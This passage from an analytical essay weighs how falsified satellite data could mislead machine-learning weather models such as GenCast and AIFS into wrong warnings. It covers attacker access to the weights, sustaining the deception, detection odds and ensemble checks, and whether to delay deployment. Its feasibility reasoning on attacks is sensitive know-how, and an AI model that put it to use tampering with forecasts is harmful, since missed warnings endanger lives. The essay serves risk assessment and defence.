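These models produce forecasts, not warnings. According to ECMWF, national weather services turn its forecasts into warnings, although commercial customers and United Nations bodies also act on the forecasts. According to the National Weather Service, staff at the US National Hurricane Center tested learned models with partners before using them for operational decisions, then began to include them as guidance during the 2025 season.

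### From a misled model to a wrong warning

The step from "researchers misled a model" to "warnings would be wrong" depends on six premises:

1. The attacker gets false measurements past quality control.
2. Data assimilation turns those measurements into the grid changes that the attack needs.
3. The attacker has the weights of the model version in use.
4. The attacker can predict the coming state of the atmosphere well enough to prepare the false measurements in time.
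5. The attacker keeps up the deception over successive forecasts until people act.
6. The false forecast survives comparison with other forecasts, and a weather service issues or withholds a warning because of it.

The published attacks did not test the first two premises. The last four concern daily operations.

If the six premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, all six would hold only one time in 64. But they are not independent, because a government that runs its own satellites and employs its own meteorologists could satisfy several at once. It could also wait for a day when the weather suited its plan. Imgrund and colleagues think such attacks may be beyond ordinary cybercriminals but are promising for well-resourced attackers such as states.

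### Having the weights of the version in use

For AIFS, this premise is easy to satisfy, because ECMWF publishes the weights of both the single and the ensemble version. For NOAA's models, an attacker could at least start from a similar model, because NOAA fine-tuned Google DeepMind's public GraphCast weights on its own recent analyses. NOAA says it created the 31 slightly different members of a demonstration version of its ensemble by saving the network at several points during this training. An attacker with only the original GraphCast weights would have to mislead many modified copies at once.

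The copies also change. On 27 July 2026, the US National Weather Service replaced AIGFS with a version that it had trained with a different error measure and fine-tuned on four years of analyses (*Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)*, 2026). An attack computed on the old version might still work on the new one. About half of an attack's effect on rain carried over from GenCast to GraphCast, and two versions of one model probably have more in common than GenCast and GraphCast do. No published test has measured how much of an attack's effect carries over after an operational upgrade.

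Upgrading the analysis system that supplies a model's starting conditions can also make its forecasts worse, without any attacker. Before ECMWF changed its analysis system in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry started several models from two months of trial analyses and compared the errors with those of forecasts started from the old analyses (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026). Forecasts from the physics-based IFS improved. Those from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed, while those from GraphCast, Aurora and the previous version of AIFS got worse. GraphCast's six-day forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and their errors there grew.

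Developers had fine-tuned all three of the models that got worse. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain that fine-tuning gives the best forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. ECMWF therefore trained AIFS version 2 partly on trial data from the new system. It also stopped running GraphCast, Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet in real time. Robustness tests on those four models are now evidence about their designs rather than about forecasts that ECMWF issues. Tests on AIFS need repeating after each upgrade.

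### Attacking without the weights

If a developer keeps the weights private, an attacker has to learn from the model's responses to falsified live measurements. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials at 12-hour steps would take 500 days. By the same arithmetic, they would take 250 days at a centre that forecasts every six hours and 125 days at one that forecasts every three. Faster forecasts don't solve the attacker's main problem, which is that the weather changes between trials, so the attacker never tests two falsifications on the same starting state. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that the attacker would probably need a single pattern that works in many weather situations. Every trial also gives the centre another chance to notice false data.

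Training a copy of the model on published forecasts may be faster than Imgrund and colleagues suggest, even though the attacker cannot choose the inputs. A 15-day forecast with six-hour steps contains 60 examples of how the model turns one state into the next. Four such forecasts a day give about 88,000 examples a year, while 40 years of ERA5 contain about 58,000 six-hour steps. The forecasts overlap heavily and may leave out some of the model's variables, so they contain less information than 88,000 independent, complete examples would. Even so, keeping the weights private gives only limited protection if complete forecasts are published.

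### Predicting the coming state

Even an attacker who has the model's weights must forecast its starting states to design the false readings. With 12-hour steps, the later of GenCast's two input states is 24 hours ahead of the last analysis the attacker has. If forecast errors double every day, the attacker's forecast will be wrong by about 1.4 times the background error, which is some 20 times the size of the attacker's changes.

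The attacker can tolerate some error in the prediction because the attack adds an offset to whatever the satellite measures. An error only makes the pattern of offsets less suitable for the day's weather. For small changes, the share of the effect that remains is the cosine similarity between the best pattern for the predicted state and the best pattern for the actual one.

The largest changes in the GenCast experiments were nearly twice as large as those that produced false extreme wind or heat. If the effect is proportional to the size of the changes, an attacker making the largest changes could still produce such a forecast when the pattern computed from one day's forecast has a similarity of about 0.6 to the pattern computed from the next day's analysis. It is unknown whether real patterns are that similar. Researchers could find out by using the published attack code to compute the changes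 on a forecast state, then adding them to the analysis that followed.

### Keeping up the deception

The experiments altered one pair of starting states and examined the forecast for two days later. In that time, ECMWF would issue eight more forecasts and the German weather service sixteen, each starting from an analysis with new measurements. A false storm that vanished from the next forecast would probably not lead to an evacuation.

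The attacker's aim determines how long the deception has to last. A trader who wants to move electricity prices may need only one false wind forecast, because ECMWF publishes its open data as soon as each forecast is ready. An attacker who wants to hide a hurricane has to keep every forecast wrong until it is too late to prepare, while the real storm grows and more instruments observe it.

The false changes also have less time to grow as the event approaches, but this may not protect rain forecasts much. In the tests by Ueyama and colleagues, a restricted version of the GenCast attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas even with only 12 hours to act.

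Imgrund and colleagues accept that an attack becomes more complex if it has to be sustained. But sustaining it could also help the attacker, because false readings can build up through the background forecast in areas with few other instruments.

A longer attack would face two obstacles. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over a given place only about twice a day, so at a centre that produces an analysis every six hours, roughly half the analyses would contain no new false readings for that place. Meanwhile, genuine measurements would pull the analysis back towards the truth. A longer attack also gives more chances to detect it. In the idealised variance test on the analysis, an attack that faked extreme wind had a 3% chance of setting off an alarm. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one alarm over eight analyses is about 22%, although false alarms would also accumulate.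 For false extreme rain, the probability over eight analyses would be less than 2%.

No published experiment has followed an attack through repeated cycles of assimilation and forecasting, so it is unclear whether persistence helps the attacker or the defender more.

### Surviving comparison with other forecasts

If a false analysis would mislead any good model, a physics-based forecast that starts from the same analysis can't expose it. ECMWF, for example, says that the ensemble version of AIFS and its main physics-based forecast share an initial state.

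An attack might instead exploit a flaw that only learned models have. All 31 learned forecasts in NOAA's combined ensemble might then show a false hurricane while the 31 physics-based ones show none, giving a combined probability of 50%. If the attack removed a real hurricane from the learned forecasts while all the physics-based ones still showed it, the probability would also be 50%. Authorities would probably prepare for a hurricane at that probability, so pooling protects better against hidden storms than against invented ones. A forecaster who looked at the two sets of forecasts separately would see that they disagreed completely, but a user who received only the combined probability would not.

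Canada's physics-based forecast offers a weaker check. In its usual form, the method that pulls one model towards another adds a term to the physical equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=F(x)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,S\,(x_{\text{AI}}-x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the physics-based model, $F$ stands for the physical equations, $x_{\text{AI}}$ is the learned forecast, $S$ is a filter that keeps only large-scale patterns, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull. If differences between the two forecasts would double every day on their own, a pull strong enough to halve them every day stops them from growing. The physics-based forecast then follows the learned one, including its large-scale mistakes. A false hurricane track would probably carry over, because large-scale winds steer hurricanes, but a false local downpour might not, because the physical equations still control small-scale weather.

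Forecasts from other centres provide a further check. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues welcome the growing number of operational learned models and name those from Germany, Canada and the United States. The Canadian and American models both build on GraphCast, so they are not fully independent of each other. Germany's AICON is more independent because its training data come from the country's own system. Each centre also has its own data assimilation, so the same false satellite readings would produce a different pattern in each analysis. An attack designed for one centre should therefore be less effective at the others, even though they share most of the satellites.

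Renate Hagedorn, vice-president of the Deutscher Wetterdienst, says that human advice remains decisive in critical situations, while AI helps produce standard products automatically. False forecasts could therefore reach users of the automatic products without a meteorologist seeing them. Imgrund and colleagues add that statistical corrections applied after the forecast are unlikely to remove the error because they start from the false output.

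A good record can make forecasters more likely to believe a false forecast. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* reports that WeatherNext was the best individual model for both hurricane track and intensity in the Center's review of 2025. If it disagreed with the other models about the next hurricane, forecasters would have good reason to trust it. But the record is short. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tropical storms and five hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season, and it covers accuracy on real data, not falsified data.

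### What passed and failed tests prove

One clearly successful attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable to an attacker with the stated access and budget. It does not show how often such attacks would succeed in practice, or that someone with less access could carry them out.

A failed attack proves much less, because a stronger search may succeed, as one did on GenCast where two older methods had mostly failed.

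Random tests support a different kind of conclusion. Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of ordinary cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
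| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With four forecasts a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean about 15 failures a year. The trials also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the model. If only one case in 1,000 involves a major hurricane, 300 trials have a 74% chance of including none. Repeating one forecast 300 times with different noise provides little evidence about other dates.

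A set of 300 trials, even a perfectly representative one, estimates how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, not on inputs an adversary chooses. An adversary needs to find only one input that causes a failure. A model that fails on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass all 300 trials, but an adversary who found that input could make it fail every time.

Ueyama and colleagues pushed the forecast rain below the extreme threshold in all 219 of their cases. By the same formula, the attack's success rate is probably above 98.6% if those cases are representative of extreme rain in other years. This rate applies to someone who can change GenCast's input grid directly. Multiplying it by a guess about satellite security would not give the risk of a wrong warning, because the other premises also have to hold.

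### Should weather services wait?

The advice from Imgrund and colleagues to delay large-scale deployment until the data sources can be fully trusted implies a comparison between two ways of forecasting, since weather services that wait will rely on physics-based forecasts from the same satellites. Let $q$ be the number of attacks per year. Let $D_{\text{with}}$ and $D_{\text{without}}$ be the average harm from an attack with and without learned models in use, and let $B$ be the yearly benefit of learned models when nobody attacks. Waiting is better if

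$$q\,(D_{\text{with}}-D_{\text{without}})>B$$

The GenCast experiments provide evidence that $D_{\text{with}}$ could be large. Nobody ran a physics-based model on the same false data, so the experiments provide no evidence about $D_{\text{without}}$. If a physics-based model would be misled just as badly, waiting would not protect against attacks, however frequent they were.

In a fair comparison, researchers would pass the same falsified measurements through a full assimilation system, then run the learned model, the physics-based model and the combination that a forecasting centre actually uses. They should also search for the most harmful measurements for each system, using the same budget and computing time. They should report the number of false and missed warnings, because a large error over an empty ocean may harm nobody.

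Mahendran and colleagues stress that harmful changes are harder to find for physics-based models, which is why computing time matters. Anyone who downloads a learned model's weights can calculate such changes on ordinary machine-learning hardware and practise in private. Learned models could therefore increase the number of capable attackers, even if both kinds of model are equally sensitive to the changes.

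The benefit $B$ is better established. NOAA's learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by about a day compared with its physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext helped predict Hurricane Melissa's landfall in Jamaica in October 2025. Google DeepMind quotes the head of Jamaica's weather service as saying that early evacuation and better preparation save lives. Waiting would give up such gains every year to prevent an attack that may never happen.

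There is still a serious case for precaution. In the worst case described by Mahendran and colleagues, a hostile state tampers with satellite data and the forecast misses an extreme event. They consider this very unlikely, but people could die for lack of a warning, and that harm can't be undone. Several countries now use models derived from GraphCast, so one weakness could affect many forecasts at once.

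The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence of safety. When Mahendran and colleagues reported none in February 2026, AIFS had been operational for less than a year. If attacks happen at random, a year without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. That limit also assumes that someone would have noticed any attack.

Physics-based forecasting has never met the standard of full trust in every data source either, so that standard alone can't justify preferring it. The recommendation is much stronger if "large-scale deployment" means replacing physics-based models, which Imgrund and colleagues thought in 2025 was about to happen. Replacement would remove a check that works against at least some attacks, and a weather service could not quickly restore that check after dismissing its modellers and giving up its supercomputer time.

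So far the centres have added learned models without retiring the physics-based ones. Canada has come closest to losing that independent check on them, because its new system pulls the physics-based forecast towards GEML's. Running the physics-based model a second time without that pull would take more computing, but it would give forecasters a result that errors in GEML could not have affected.
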